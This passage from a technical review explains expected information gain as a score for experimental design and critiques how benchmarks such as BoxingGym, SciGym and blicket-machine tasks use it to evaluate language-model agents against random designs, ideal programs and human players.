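Here x is the candidate experiment, y its outcome, x\* a randomly drawn future input and y\* the outcome to be predicted there. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. It generally led to more accurate predictions than a score based on information about parameters, and its advantage was largest when the pool contained many irrelevant examples. With the parameter-based score, accuracy got worse as the pool grew, because that score is higher for unusual examples and a larger pool contains more of them.

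The outbreak example has the same gap. If every future question is about late times, when nearly everyone is infected whatever the rate, a count at time 1 gives a lot of information about the rate but improves the predictions very little.

*When, Where, How* (2026) calculates EPIG without explicit parameters by using a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance to predict missing entries in a table from the other rows. The method adds the candidate row to the table with each of its possible labels in turn and records how the predictions for the target rows change. The candidate scores zero if no label would change any of these predictions. In principle, a tester could do the same with any agent that can state predictions, without listing hypotheses for it. But the agent's predictions would have to be consistent from one query to the next, and Filbry and colleagues found that language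 models' predictions often are not.

EPIG also requires someone to know what the future questions will be. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018) point out in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* that seeking information for its own sake may be sensible for people who expect to reuse it in a different task. A laboratory agent could defend an experiment that its present assignment does not need on the same grounds. Testers can reasonably reject that defence only if they told the agent what it would have to predict.

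### When the model is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay warned that measures of expected informativeness depend on this assumption, "which may prove to be their main weakness". The general name for the problem is misspecification, meaning that the true process lies outside the hypothesis space or breaks the model's assumptions.

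Suppose a trial tests whether a drug helps or does nothing. Half of all patients recover without it. The model represents "the drug helps" as a 90% recovery rate, but the actual rate with the drug is 60%. In the trial, 12 of 20 treated patients recover. Starting from even odds, each recovery multiplies the odds that the drug helps by 0.9/0.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5. The probability that it helps falls to 0.003. The trial has removed 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, but nearly all the probability is now on the wrong answer.

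Choosing designs by EIG makes this worse. Suppose the trial could also use a low dose. The model predicts that 60% of patients will recover at that dose if the drug helps, but the true rate is 52%. The next table compares the doses for the first patient. Its last column shows the average change in the log odds that the drug helps, calculated from the true recovery rates.

| Dose | Recovery predicted if the drug helps | True recovery | EIG (bits) | Average change in log odds (bits) |
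|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 60% | 0.147 | −0.420 |
| Low | 60% | 52% | 0.007 | −0.018 |

The full dose has 20 times the EIG of the low dose, and it leads the trial towards the wrong conclusion more than 20 times as fast. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), EIG is so fragile here because it uses the same outcome probabilities twice, once in the posterior and once in the average over possible results. An error in them therefore distorts both.

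Sloman and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where the task was to choose between models of how people think. With a wrong prior over the models' parameters, the data could favour the wrong model, and choosing questions by EIG made this more likely. This is the opposite of their result for estimating a parameter. A model's prediction is an average over the parameter values it allows, so a bad prior can distort the true model's predictions and make a false model look better. EIG then selects questions on which these distorted predictions differ from the other model's. When the task is to estimate a parameter, a bad prior does not change the prediction for each candidate value. When questions are chosen adaptively, an early mistake can also affect all the later evidence, because each posterior determines what data the experimenter collects next.

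Abdulsamad and colleagues' fix treats experimental design as a game against an imaginary opponent. The experimenter chooses how to pick designs. The opponent then alters the prior and the outcome probabilities to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, within a limit on how far the altered model may depart from the original. The experimenter should make the choice that does best in this worst case. The solution also requires the experimenter to update using a version of Bayes' rule in which each outcome probability is raised to a power α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is the ordinary rule. As α approaches 0, the experimenter trusts the model less, until no experiment has any value.

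With α at 0.5, the drug trial would end with a 5% probability that the drug helps, instead of 0.3%. The conclusion is less confident but still wrong, because discounting the evidence does not add a 60% recovery rate to the hypotheses under consideration. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing any data, and *Optimal experimental design* treats how large the opponent's limit should be as an open question. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead replaces the outcome probabilities in the update with a loss function that is less sensitive to a wrong model. Its method performed about as well as standard EIG when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

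Another response is to look for flaws in the model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two measures to use alongside EIG. One measures the information gained or lost relative to the true process when an experimenter plans with a flawed model. The other is high for experiments whose data would reveal that the model has failed. The drug trial shows why the second measure is needed. After 20 patients, the scorer assigns almost all the probability to the drug doing nothing, so treating one more patient has an EIG of less than 0.002 bits. Yet if the trial continued and 120 of 200 patients recovered, it would be clear that neither hypothesis fits, because a 50% recovery rate produces at least that many recoveries only about three times in a thousand. An agent that continued the trial because it doubted the model would still score almost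 nothing on EIG.

### Experiments that pay off later

Some experiments are valuable only in combination with others. Suppose a meter that tests water reads either "contaminated" or "clean", but someone may have swapped its two labels. Let θ be 1 if the water is contaminated and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if the labels are swapped and 0 if not. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The meter reads "contaminated" (y = 1) when exactly one of θ and b is 1, so y = θ XOR b.

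Taking a reading has an EIG of 0 bits about θ, because "contaminated" appears half the time whether or not the water is contaminated. Checking the labels also has an EIG of 0 bits, because they don't depend on whether the water is contaminated. Doing both reveals θ and gains the full 1 bit.

Suppose a third option is a poor test that gives the right answer 60% of the time, with independent errors, for an EIG of 0.029 bits. An experimenter who always picks the design with the highest immediate EIG (myopic choice) will run the poor test twice, because the other two options have zero EIG at both steps. The two poor tests yield 0.057 bits in total, while an experimenter who planned both steps together would have gained 1 bit.

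The total EIG of a run ranks these two experimenters correctly, because checking the labels is worth 1 bit once the reading is known, and 0 + 1 = 1. Scoring each choice against the best immediate alternative would count the planner's first step as an error. Scoring whole runs avoids this, as does crediting each choice with the information it makes available later. However, planning ahead takes much more computation. With ten designs and two possible outcomes for each, choosing the best next step takes ten calculations of EIG, while looking three steps ahead takes 10 × 2 × 10 × 2 × 10, or 4,000. The extra computation may not always be worthwhile. For the eight water samples, repeated halving is both the myopic choice and the best plan, and Kriz and colleagues found that looking ahead helped language models less in ordinary questioning than in a task built around a preparatory step.

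Counting nuisance parameters would also fix the XOR example. A scorer who wants to know both θ and b would give the reading and the label check 1 bit each. But the same scorer would give 4 bits to measuring the concentration in the mixed water samples, which doesn't help find the answer. Calibrating an instrument and collecting irrelevant facts both teach the agent something other than the answer, but only calibration helps it find the answer later. A tester who sees only the first step therefore cannot tell which one the agent is doing.

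### Costs and new hypotheses

EIG does not account for the cost of an experiment. Suppose it costs £10 to prepare each sample for a pool and nothing to run the test. Halving the eight samples means preparing four, then two, then one, which costs £70. Testing them one at a time until the contaminated one is identified costs £43.75 on average, even though testing a single sample has a lower EIG at the start than testing a pool of four. Halving is cheaper only if running each test costs more than about £19.

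Dividing EIG by cost is a simple correction that would choose individual tests here, but it assumes that every bit is worth the same amount, which often isn't true. Coenen and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where missing a fatal disease is far worse than missing a harmless one, and a test that could change the treatment is worth more than one that could not, however much information each provides. If the water company will shut off the supply whichever sample is contaminated, identifying the sample doesn't help with that decision. DeGroot adds that when utility is not simply the value of the decision minus the cost of the experiment, the experimenter needs to know the whole range of gains an experiment might bring, not just the average.

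A scorer can add known prices to EIG, but giving credit for a new hypothesis is much harder. Suppose the laboratory's three pools, fixed in advance as described earlier, all test positive. Only sample 1 is in every pool, so uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 0. But the testing chemical may be contaminated, which would turn every test positive. A careful chemist would test pure water as a control. The original eight hypotheses all assume a clean testing chemical, so under them pure water is certain to test negative and the control has an EIG of zero at every stage.

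If the list had included the contaminated chemical from the start, as a ninth hypothesis with the same probability as the others, the control would have had an EIG of 0.503 bits before the first test. After three positive results, sample 1 and the chemical would have been equally likely, so the control's EIG would have been one bit, the maximum. Without the chemical on the list, the same control has an EIG of zero.

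EIG applies only to experiments, so it does not measure the value of thinking of the ninth hypothesis. Thinking of it even looks like a step backwards when measured by entropy, because a laboratory that thinks of the chemical after the third test goes from 0 bits of uncertainty to 1.

Listing every possibility in advance is rarely practical. Coenen and colleagues count 3 possible causal structures without loops for two variables, 25 for three, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. They also describe people asking questions with no hypotheses in mind, as when someone in an unfamiliar city asks a friend where to eat. Adding a catch-all hypothesis of "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because calculating EIG requires the probability of every outcome under every hypothesis, and nobody can say what "something else" predicts.

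The logarithmic score behind Bernardo's argument rewards the new idea only once the truth is known. If the chemical was the cause, the laboratory that never considered it gave the truth a probability of zero and scores minus infinity, while the laboratory that thought of it gave the truth a probability of one half and scores −1. EIG does not capture this difference because it averages over the scorer's own hypotheses before anyone knows the answer. In a simulated laboratory, the tester knows the answer and can score an agent's final probabilities against it, as well as the EIG of the agent's experiments, provided that the agent can name explanations that are not on the tester's list.

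## Simulated laboratories that score agents by information gain

In *BoxingGym*, the source of the outbreak example, Gandhi and colleagues wrote ten simulated environments as generative models. Each has a prior over hidden quantities and a rule that gives the probability of any outcome for any design, so a tester can calculate the EIG of every experiment an agent chooses. Unlike in the drug trial, the scorer cannot have the wrong model, because the same model produces both the data and the score.

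| Environment | What the agent chooses | What it sees | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location finding | A point on a plane | Signal strength there | Positions of three sources |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A sum now, a larger sum later, and the delay | Which one a person takes | How steeply the person discounts the future, and how erratically they choose |
| Death process | A time | Number infected | Infection rate |
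| Item response theory | A student and an exam question | Right or wrong | Abilities of the students, difficulty and discrimination of the questions |
| Dugongs (sea cows) | An age | Length | Three parameters of a growth curve |
| Peregrines | A time | Number of falcons | Four coefficients of a population curve |
| Mastectomy | A patient | Alive or dead | Baseline death rate and the effect of metastasis |
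| Predator–prey | A time | Both populations | Rates of birth, death and predation |
| Emotions | Prizes, odds and result of a wheel spin | A sentence on how the player feels | Weights linking the result to eight emotions |
| Moral Machines | Two groups of people or pets in a car accident | Which group a participant saves, and why | Weights on traits such as age and species |

In the last two environments, a language model plays the participant by turning numbers from the generative model into a sentence. For emotions, the sentence must contain no numbers and mention only the strongest feelings. The agent sees only this sentence, so a score calculated from the underlying numbers would credit it with information it never received.

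### How a run works

Each run has a goal, such as predicting how many people will be infected at a new time. In half of the conditions, the prompt includes subject knowledge. For example, the discounting prompt describes a person choosing between money today and more money later. Without that knowledge, the same prompt mentions only a binary response to three positive integers. The comparison tests whether background knowledge helps or misleads the agent.

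The agent runs ten experiments one at a time. It answers ten prediction questions after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 experiments, and Gandhi and colleagues average the results over five runs. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of OpenThinker, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

To standardise the prediction error, they subtract the error of a fixed guess at the average outcome, ε₀, and divide by the spread of outcomes, σ₀:

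standardised error = (ε − ε₀) / σ₀

A perfect prediction has ε = 0 and scores −ε₀/σ₀, which varies between environments, so an error of −0.08 on dugongs is not necessarily worse than one of −1.06 on infections.

A separate set of runs tests whether the agent can explain what it found. After ten experiments, the agent writes a short explanation, and a second model, which Gandhi and colleagues call the novice, makes predictions from that text alone. The novice is always GPT-4o. The length limit should favour explanations that state a general pattern over ones that list results, but one of GPT-4o's explanations in the exam environment mostly listed which students had answered which questions correctly.

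### What makes a count informative

The outbreak environment, which statisticians call the death process, shows how EIG ranks designs. Suppose the infection rate in a population of 50 is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability.

| Time of the count | Share infected if the rate is 0.5 | Share infected if the rate is 2 | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
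| 20 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.001 |

At time 0.01, the infected share under one rate is four times the share under the other, but among 50 people the expected counts are only 0.25 and 1, so zero infections is a common result under both rates. At time 1, the expected counts are about 20 and 43, far enough apart that random variation would rarely make one rate look like the other.

Counting at any time between 0.3 and 3 works almost as well, with an EIG of at least 0.95 bits in this two-rate version. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives the allowed times for this environment as 0 to 2, so an agent that picked a time in that range at random would score at least 0.95 bits in 85% of cases. The real environment is harder because the rate can take any positive value, but a task with so many good designs is a weak test of an agent's skill in choosing one.

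### Regret against random designs

An EIG of 0.3 bits might be the highest available or only a small fraction of it. Gandhi and colleagues therefore draw 100 random designs, estimate the EIG of each by nested Monte Carlo, and subtract the EIG of the agent's design from the highest estimate. They call this difference the information regret, and lower is better.

The best of 100 random designs is a strong reference. The chance that at least one of them is in the best 5% of all designs is 99.4%, and for the best 1% it is 63%, regardless of the size of the design space. In the Moral Machines environment, two groups of three characters each, drawn from 18 types, already allow more than two million designs, yet the best of 100 random ones would still typically be in the top 1% or so. An agent has room to beat random search if a few designs are far better than the merely good ones, because random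 search is likely to miss those few.

Random search covers nearly all of a small design space. The exam environment has six students and six questions, so there are 36 possible pairs, and 100 random draws include any particular pair 94% of the time. Coverage doesn't matter for the first experiment, because the prior is the same for every student and for every question. All 36 pairs therefore have the same EIG, and any choice has a true regret of zero.

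Regret is negative when an agent's design has a higher EIG than the reference, the best of 100 random designs, because the formula in Gandhi and colleagues' code documentation does not set such values to zero. An agent that chose at random would achieve this about once in 101 attempts. Negative and positive values can offset each other, so average regret can hide the fact that an agent alternates between excellent and useless experiments.

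Noise in the estimates, by contrast, raises measured regret, because the reference is the highest of 100 estimates and random error has probably inflated it. Suppose every design has an EIG of 0.531 bits, the same as the pooled water test that errs 10% of the time. An agent would still appear to have positive regret. With 1,000 simulated outcomes per estimate, the standard error is 0.03 bits, and the highest of 100 independent estimates will be about 0.08 bits too high on average. With 100 simulated outcomes, the excess is about 0.24 bits.

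The documentation leaves some doubt about which of these applies. Its outline of the EIG calculation defaults to 1,000 simulated outcomes. The command that computes regret has a setting of 100. Based on the paper, this should be the number of random designs, but it is labelled in a comment as the number of samples for the Monte Carlo estimate. Adding a random agent's regret to the results would help with both problems, because it would show how far a random choice falls below the reference under the same noise.

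### Combining environments and experiments

Averaging regret over environments is hard to justify, because the amount of information on offer differs so much. The 1-bit ceiling on yes/no outcomes applies to the discounting, exam and mastectomy environments, but a numerical measurement has no such ceiling. If both the quantity and the measurement error follow bell curves, the EIG is

½ log₂(1 + variance of the quantity / variance of the error)

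Gandhi and colleagues give dugong lengths a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the prior left the length at some age uncertain by a standard deviation of 1, one measurement would have an EIG of 2.04 bits. A design that fell 0.5 bits short would then lose about a quarter of the available information, whereas the same shortfall on a yes/no question would miss at least half. Both shortfalls count equally in an average in bits, and environments with wide-ranging outcomes get the most weight. Dividing each design's EIG by that of the reference before averaging would be fairer.

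Summing regret over a run also reintroduces luck, because each experiment's regret depends on the outcomes of earlier experiments, though not on its own outcome. In the example of the eight water samples, an agent that always tests one sample alone has a regret of 0.456 bits on its first choice, relative to pooling four. If that test finds the contaminated sample, nothing is left to learn, so every later design has an EIG of zero and the total regret stays at 0.456 bits. If the contaminated sample is among the last three, the total reaches 1.64 bits, even though the agent followed the same rule.

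### Which beliefs and which equation the score uses

From the second experiment onwards, the score is correct only if the scorer updates its prior, as the paper specifies. Gandhi and colleagues outline the calculation in their code documentation, where the scorer correctly draws hypotheses from the posterior given the existing data. But the calculation also needs the average probability of each outcome, and the outline does not show which hypotheses that average covers.

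If that average still used the original prior, repeating an error-free pool of four would again score 1 bit instead of zero. The outline simplifies the program, so this is not evidence that the published figures contain the error, but anyone who relies on regret values computed after the first experiment should check that step.

The prior also differs between the paper and the documentation. In the discounting environment, a reward of R dollars in D days is worth R/(1 + kD) dollars today, and the logarithm of k has a normal distribution with mean −4.25. The standard deviation is 1.5 in the paper and 0.5 in the documentation. The next table shows approximate EIGs under each prior for an example question from the documentation and for one with a longer delay.

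| Question to the participant | EIG if the spread is 1.5 (bits) | EIG if the spread is 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 now or $100 in 7 days? | 0.28 | about 0 |
| $50 now or $100 in 70 days? | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Under the narrower prior, almost everyone would wait a week for $100 rather than take $50 now, so the first question would reveal very little. Under the wider prior, about 6% of people discount steeply enough to take the $50, so the question is worth asking. The best question is similar under both priors, but an agent that asks about short delays would lose more marks under the narrower one.

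Regret is also calculated using the true equation. An agent with no subject knowledge in its prompt is not told that infections level off, so it might sensibly count infections once early and once very late to see the shape of the curve. The score assumes that shape and rewards only information about the infection rate, so the late count earns almost nothing. Regret in this condition therefore reflects both poor choices and reasonable attempts to discover the shape of the curve.

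### What the 2024 and 2025 models did

GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models that Gandhi and colleagues tested, and it predicted well in several environments. Qwen2.5-32B had higher regret but also predicted well in some of them. The outbreak example suggests that one reason may be that when most designs are good enough, a model can choose one with less expected information gain than the reference and still collect the data it needs.

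The effect of subject knowledge was mixed. The next table gives GPT-4o's standardised prediction error before any experiments and after ten.

| Prediction | With subject knowledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine population | 1.95 → −0.57 | 1.30 → −0.65 |
| Predator and prey populations | 0.38 → −0.31 | 0.75 → −0.42 |
| Number infected | 0.54 → −1.06 | −0.31 → −1.04 |
| Dugong length | −0.04 → −0.08 | −0.04 → −0.08 |
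| Exam answers | 0.12 → −0.24 | 0.08 → 0.00 |
| Signal strength | 0.30 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.86 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.32 → 0.27 |
| Discounting choices | 0.32 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 1.04 |

GPT-4o's error fell sharply on peregrines partly because it started far worse than the fixed guess. It could have learned roughly how many falcons there were from a few counts at almost any time, so the improvement is weak evidence of good design. The rise in error on discounting is about six times its standard error, so five runs are enough to show that GPT-4o's predictions got worse as it saw more choices. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model inferred too much from a few answers.

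The paper also reports that after ten experiments models often did better without subject knowledge, because some made a strong assumption at the start and never revised it. In the location environment, for instance, a model might assume that the signal weakens symmetrically around the centre of the map. GPT-4o's results only partly support this. Its final error was lower without subject knowledge on peregrines, predator–prey and mastectomy, but higher on discounting, exams and signal strength, and most of the gaps are within about two standard errors. The paper's main results table also gives different figures for GPT-4o from those above. There, the error on the number infected falls from 1.19 to 0.46, which is still worse than the fixed guess, so even the larger changes should be read with some caution.

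Some of the simulated worlds would mislead anyone who knew the subject. The paper's mastectomy formula gives the probability of death as 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the time since surgery multiplied by a death rate. Since μ cannot be negative, every patient has at least a 50% chance of being dead, even immediately after surgery. In the exam environment, according to Murphy, the discrimination of each question follows a bell curve centred on zero, so on about half of the questions the abler students are more likely to be wrong. An agent that applied ordinary knowledge of hospitals or exams would start with false beliefs about the simulation, and a rise in its error would be due as much to the simulator as to the agent.

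Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5 beat OpenThinker, a model meant to reason at length. Gandhi and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenThinker's training focused on mathematics and code. But they also limited OpenThinker to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer, including its reasoning. That is very little for such a model, so the result does not show that reasoning makes agents worse at experiments.

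### Adding a statistical model

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it can write down its theory and fit it to the data. They gave GPT-4o a tool called Box's Apprentice. Up to three times during the ten experiments, the model writes a small statistical program to explain the results so far, then uses the fitted program to help make predictions.

The tool did not reliably help. When given subject knowledge, GPT-4o with the tool had an error of 0.04 on peregrines after ten experiments, compared with −0.57 for GPT-4o alone. The error was −1.02 with the tool and −1.06 without it on infections, and 1.17 with it and 0.87 without it on discounting. Gandhi and colleagues found that the programs tended to be too simple. One program for peregrines modeled the logarithm of the population as a straight line over time, but the true curve is a cubic, which can rise, fall and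 rise again.

Another program, for the location environment, placed all three sources in a square spanning 0 to 1 in each direction. The true positions follow a bell curve centred on zero in each direction, so only about 12% of sources fall in that square. No amount of data could have led this program to the right answer. An agent's model can therefore be misspecified even when the scorer's isn't. Low regret doesn't make up for this, because an informative measurement is of little use to a program that rules out the true positions.

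The explanations were also of limited use. Novices generally predicted worse than the agents that had run the experiments, but the gap varied widely between environments. For GPT-4o with subject knowledge, the novice matched the agent on infections but had an error of 1.00 on mastectomy, compared with the agent's 0.36. On signal strength, the novice's average error of 4.75 had a standard error of 4.51, too large for the result to be interpreted. Murphy later tried the same test and dropped it because the results varied so much from run to run.

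### Scoring the recovered model instead

A different kind of laboratory scores only the agent's conclusions. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) built SciGym from 350 published models of biological systems, such as the chemical pathways inside cells. They tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on the 137 systems with fewer than ten reactions. The agent knows which substances are present and has to work out the reactions between them. The substances are labeled with random codes instead of names so that the agent cannot rely on memory.

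In up to 20 rounds, the agent can change the starting amount of a substance, see how every substance then varies over time, and analyse the results in Python. It then submits a complete model of the system. Duan and colleagues compare the model's reactions with those of the true system, and also simulate both to see how much their behaviour differs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 38% of the reactions it proposed were right, and it found 32% of the true ones, counting only what each reaction consumes and produces. These figures fell to 21% and 17% when the agent also had to identify modifiers, substances such as enzymes that change the speed of a reaction without being used up. For all the models, errors grew with the number of reactions. The submitted systems also became less accurate when Duan and colleagues slightly changed the starting amounts, so the agents had partly fitted the particular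 experiments they ran.

This approach has an advantage over regret, because an agent that chooses good experiments but learns nothing from them will fail. It also doesn't reward information irrelevant to the final model. But like the accuracy scores in *ChemDeduce*, it cannot distinguish poor experiments from misread results. An agent may miss a modifier for either reason. Duan and colleagues point out that finding a modifier takes a targeted experiment, since watching which substances appear and disappear isn't enough.

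A tester also cannot simply add EIG to SciGym, because SciGym's measurements contain no noise. In the formula for numerical measurements, each halving of the noise adds roughly one bit, without limit, so an exact measurement of a continuous quantity would have infinite EIG and most experiments would tie. A tester could avoid this by calculating EIG only about which of a finite list of possible reaction networks is correct.

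All six models did better in SciGym than when they had to propose the reactions without experiments. However, they also had no coding tools in the condition without experiments. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the agents chose their experiments, because an agent given a fixed or random set might have done just as well.

### Results from 2026 models

Murphy ran Claude Opus 4.7, with its reasoning turned off, on seven of the ten *BoxingGym* environments. The runs measured prediction error, not regret, so they cannot show whether newer models choose more informative experiments than GPT-4o did, but they do test the environments. On the exam data, two agents' predictions got slightly worse as they saw more answers, and both agents finished with a higher error than a constant guess. Murphy attributes this to the data, since eight right-or-wrong answers are too little evidence for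 anything more complex than a constant success rate. Regret may still rank designs correctly there, but the differences between those designs barely affect what anyone could learn.

In the location environment, Murphy compared a program that chose measurements by approximate EIG about the number of sources with one that measured at random places. Their predictions were equally good. A version that also tried to locate the sources did worse than random, because it kept measuring around a single suspected source. Choosing by EIG one step at a time therefore brought no benefit in this task, which is standard in the experimental design literature. Both versions used approximations, though, and exact EIG might have done better.

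*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on recent models. It compared experiments chosen by prompted models, including Claude Opus 5, with experiments chosen at random or by EIG. One EIG method used a model called Ibis0 to simulate the possible outcomes of each experiment. The EIG methods gained roughly 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model. Their advantage was largest on data about genetic associations and about the genes that cancer cells depend on, but on a third dataset, Tahoe, the best EIG method and the best prompted model tied.

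A second measure in the same work was the number of experiments each method needed to reach a given level of belief. The method using Ibis0 needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly fewer than Opus 5, which implies that Opus 5's own choices were much better than random. The two measures can give different results because a fall in entropy counts as information gain even when belief moves towards the wrong answer.

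Kuroki and colleagues compared their chemistry agents with a fixed reference design that spreads five experiments evenly over the possible conditions, which shows whether reacting to results helps at all. *CrashGym* (2026) made a similar comparison in simulated market crashes, where an agent decides after observing the market, running a fixed mix of experiments, or choosing its own experiments. It measured decision regret, which is how much worse the agent's final decision was than the best one, rather than information regret.

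For GPT-5.5, average decision regret was 10.0 with observation alone, 3.2 with the fixed mix and 1.6 when it chose its own experiments. Access to a laboratory lowered average regret for all four models tested, though for one the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. The benefit of choosing experiments was much less clear. Three models did somewhat better with their own experiments than with the fixed mix and one did worse, but the interval for every difference included zero. These were exploratory results from 48 decisions per model and condition, in simulated worlds that the researchers had already examined.

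In all these laboratories, the agent or the scorer has a reliable model. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), agents instead design experiments while working with a physics simulator that may be wrong. When they proposed a change to the model, they mostly failed to follow it with an experiment that would test it. In *BoxingGym*, such an experiment could score little above zero, because the true equation is already built into the scorer.

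## Rule-finding games that compare agents with people and an ideal experimenter

In most simulated laboratories, testers can only estimate EIG, and they often have only random designs to compare an agent with. Some puzzles from psychology are small enough to avoid both problems. They have at most a few hundred possible hypotheses and their test results are error-free, so a program can list every hypothesis, eliminate those that a result rules out, and calculate the exact information gain of any test. The same program can play the game as an ideal experimenter. Psychologists have also given these puzzles to children and adults for decades, so testers can compare agents with people.

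### The blicket machine

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel devised one such puzzle for children in 2000. The player has a few objects and a machine that lights up when the right ones, called "blickets", are on it. Blickets look no different from the other objects. The machine lights up for any single blicket under an "any one" rule, but only for all the blickets together under an "all needed" rule. The player tries combinations, then says which objects are blickets.

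Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave a version with three objects to 85 children aged four and five. They list 11 hypotheses, made up of seven possible sets of blickets if one blicket is enough to start the machine and four if it needs two together. Putting all three objects on the machine starts it under every hypothesis, so that test has an EIG of zero. It suits a child who only wants to see the light, but it won't help a child learn how the machine works. Testing one object alone starts the machine under four of the 11 hypotheses and has an EIG of 0.946 bits.

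Kosoy and colleagues also wrote two programs to play the game. One always picks the test with the highest immediate EIG, and it needed 3.72 tests on average to find the answer. The other plans the whole sequence in advance and needed 3.55, the lowest average that any series of yes/no tests can achieve with 11 equally likely hypotheses. Planning ahead therefore saved only 0.17 tests on average.

The children ran more tests than the programs and often stopped before they had enough evidence. Of those who had seen both kinds of rule demonstrated, 71% collected enough to settle the answer, compared with 32% of those who had not. Some of the tests that seemed wasted had a purpose. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and about 18% tested the empty machine. Both tests have an EIG of zero under the 11 hypotheses, none of which allows order to matter or the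 machine to start by itself. Kosoy and colleagues concluded that the children were considering a wider range of explanations than the programs included. The programs are ideal experimenters only when the correct rule is already known to be among the 11 hypotheses.

### A preference for "any one" rules

Machines did badly in early tests on the children's task. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, trained game-playing networks on the task and found that they mostly memorised the training rules and failed on new ones. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found Google's language model LaMDA "largely unable to track the causal evidence" in blicket tasks.

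*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the task into a text game for language-model agents. Two of the four or eight objects are blickets. In each move, the agent puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and sees whether the light is on. It has up to 32 moves. N objects have 2^N possible sets of blickets, and there are two possible rules: either any one blicket turns on the light, or all of them are required. That makes 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 32 for four objects and 512 for eight. A program that chose each move by its exact EIG always found the answer. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when all the blickets were required than when any one was enough.

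The "all needed" rule is not inherently harder. Under this rule, the machine stays off exactly when at least one blicket is missing, so leaving objects out gives as much information as putting them in does under the other rule. The next table shows how many of the 32 hypotheses for four objects remain after four tests when objects 1 and 2 are the blickets.

| Tests | Either blicket starts the machine | The machine needs both |
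|---|---|---|
| Each object alone | 1 | 12 |
| Each set of three objects | 12 | 1 |

Players who start with an empty machine and add one object at a time quickly solve an "any one" rule but learn little about an "all needed" rule. Players who start with a full machine and remove one object at a time do the reverse. Averaged over all 32 hypotheses, the two strategies have the same EIG. With eight objects, GX-Chen and colleagues' ideal program found the "all needed" rule slightly faster than the "any one" rule, in 12.7 moves compared with 14.6. However, their game starts with about nine in ten objects off the machine, which encourages players to add objects rather than remove them.

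They measured exploration by the share of hypotheses an agent had eliminated by the end, which makes weak players look better than they are. With eight objects and an "all needed" rule, GPT-4o eliminated 92%, leaving about 40 of the 512 hypotheses on average. Forty equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 5.3 bits, more than half of the original 9. Random moves and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each eliminated 88%. However, GPT-4o stopped after about 19 moves in runs of this kind, while the random player used all 32.

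To separate poor exploration from poor reasoning, GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models complete records of another player's moves. All the models answered more accurately about "all needed" rules when they read the ideal program's record instead of GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, even though the ideal program's record ruled out every wrong answer. It had explored no better than chance in the hardest version, so it reasoned well from evidence that it was poor at collecting. GPT-4o still did worse on "all needed" rules than on "any one" rules. In one published answer, it wrongly stated that object 2 had started the machine by itself, and concluded from this that object 5 was not a blicket.

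Adults have a similar preference. In an older experiment, people first watched a machine that worked only with two objects together, then saw ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds tended to apply the rule they had just seen, while adults tended to return to an "any one" explanation. Most of the models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this preference from human writing, but did not test this.

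They reduced it by asking the model to propose many different hypotheses, treat them all as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the model did as well on "all needed" rules as on "any one" rules. This suggests that the models struggled mainly because they seldom proposed the right kind of hypothesis.

### Adults and models at the same machine

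Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and models the same game with four objects, two of which were blickets, renamed "nexioms" so that neither people nor models would recognise the task. Players could test any combination of objects and stop whenever they liked. They then had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

The study had 306 adults in three groups of 102. Only one group chose its own tests and saw the results, and half of its members (51 people) faced each rule. Six models from 2025 played 24 trials per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of objects. The next table shows how often players got both the objects and the rule right.

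| Player | "All needed" rule | "Any one" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

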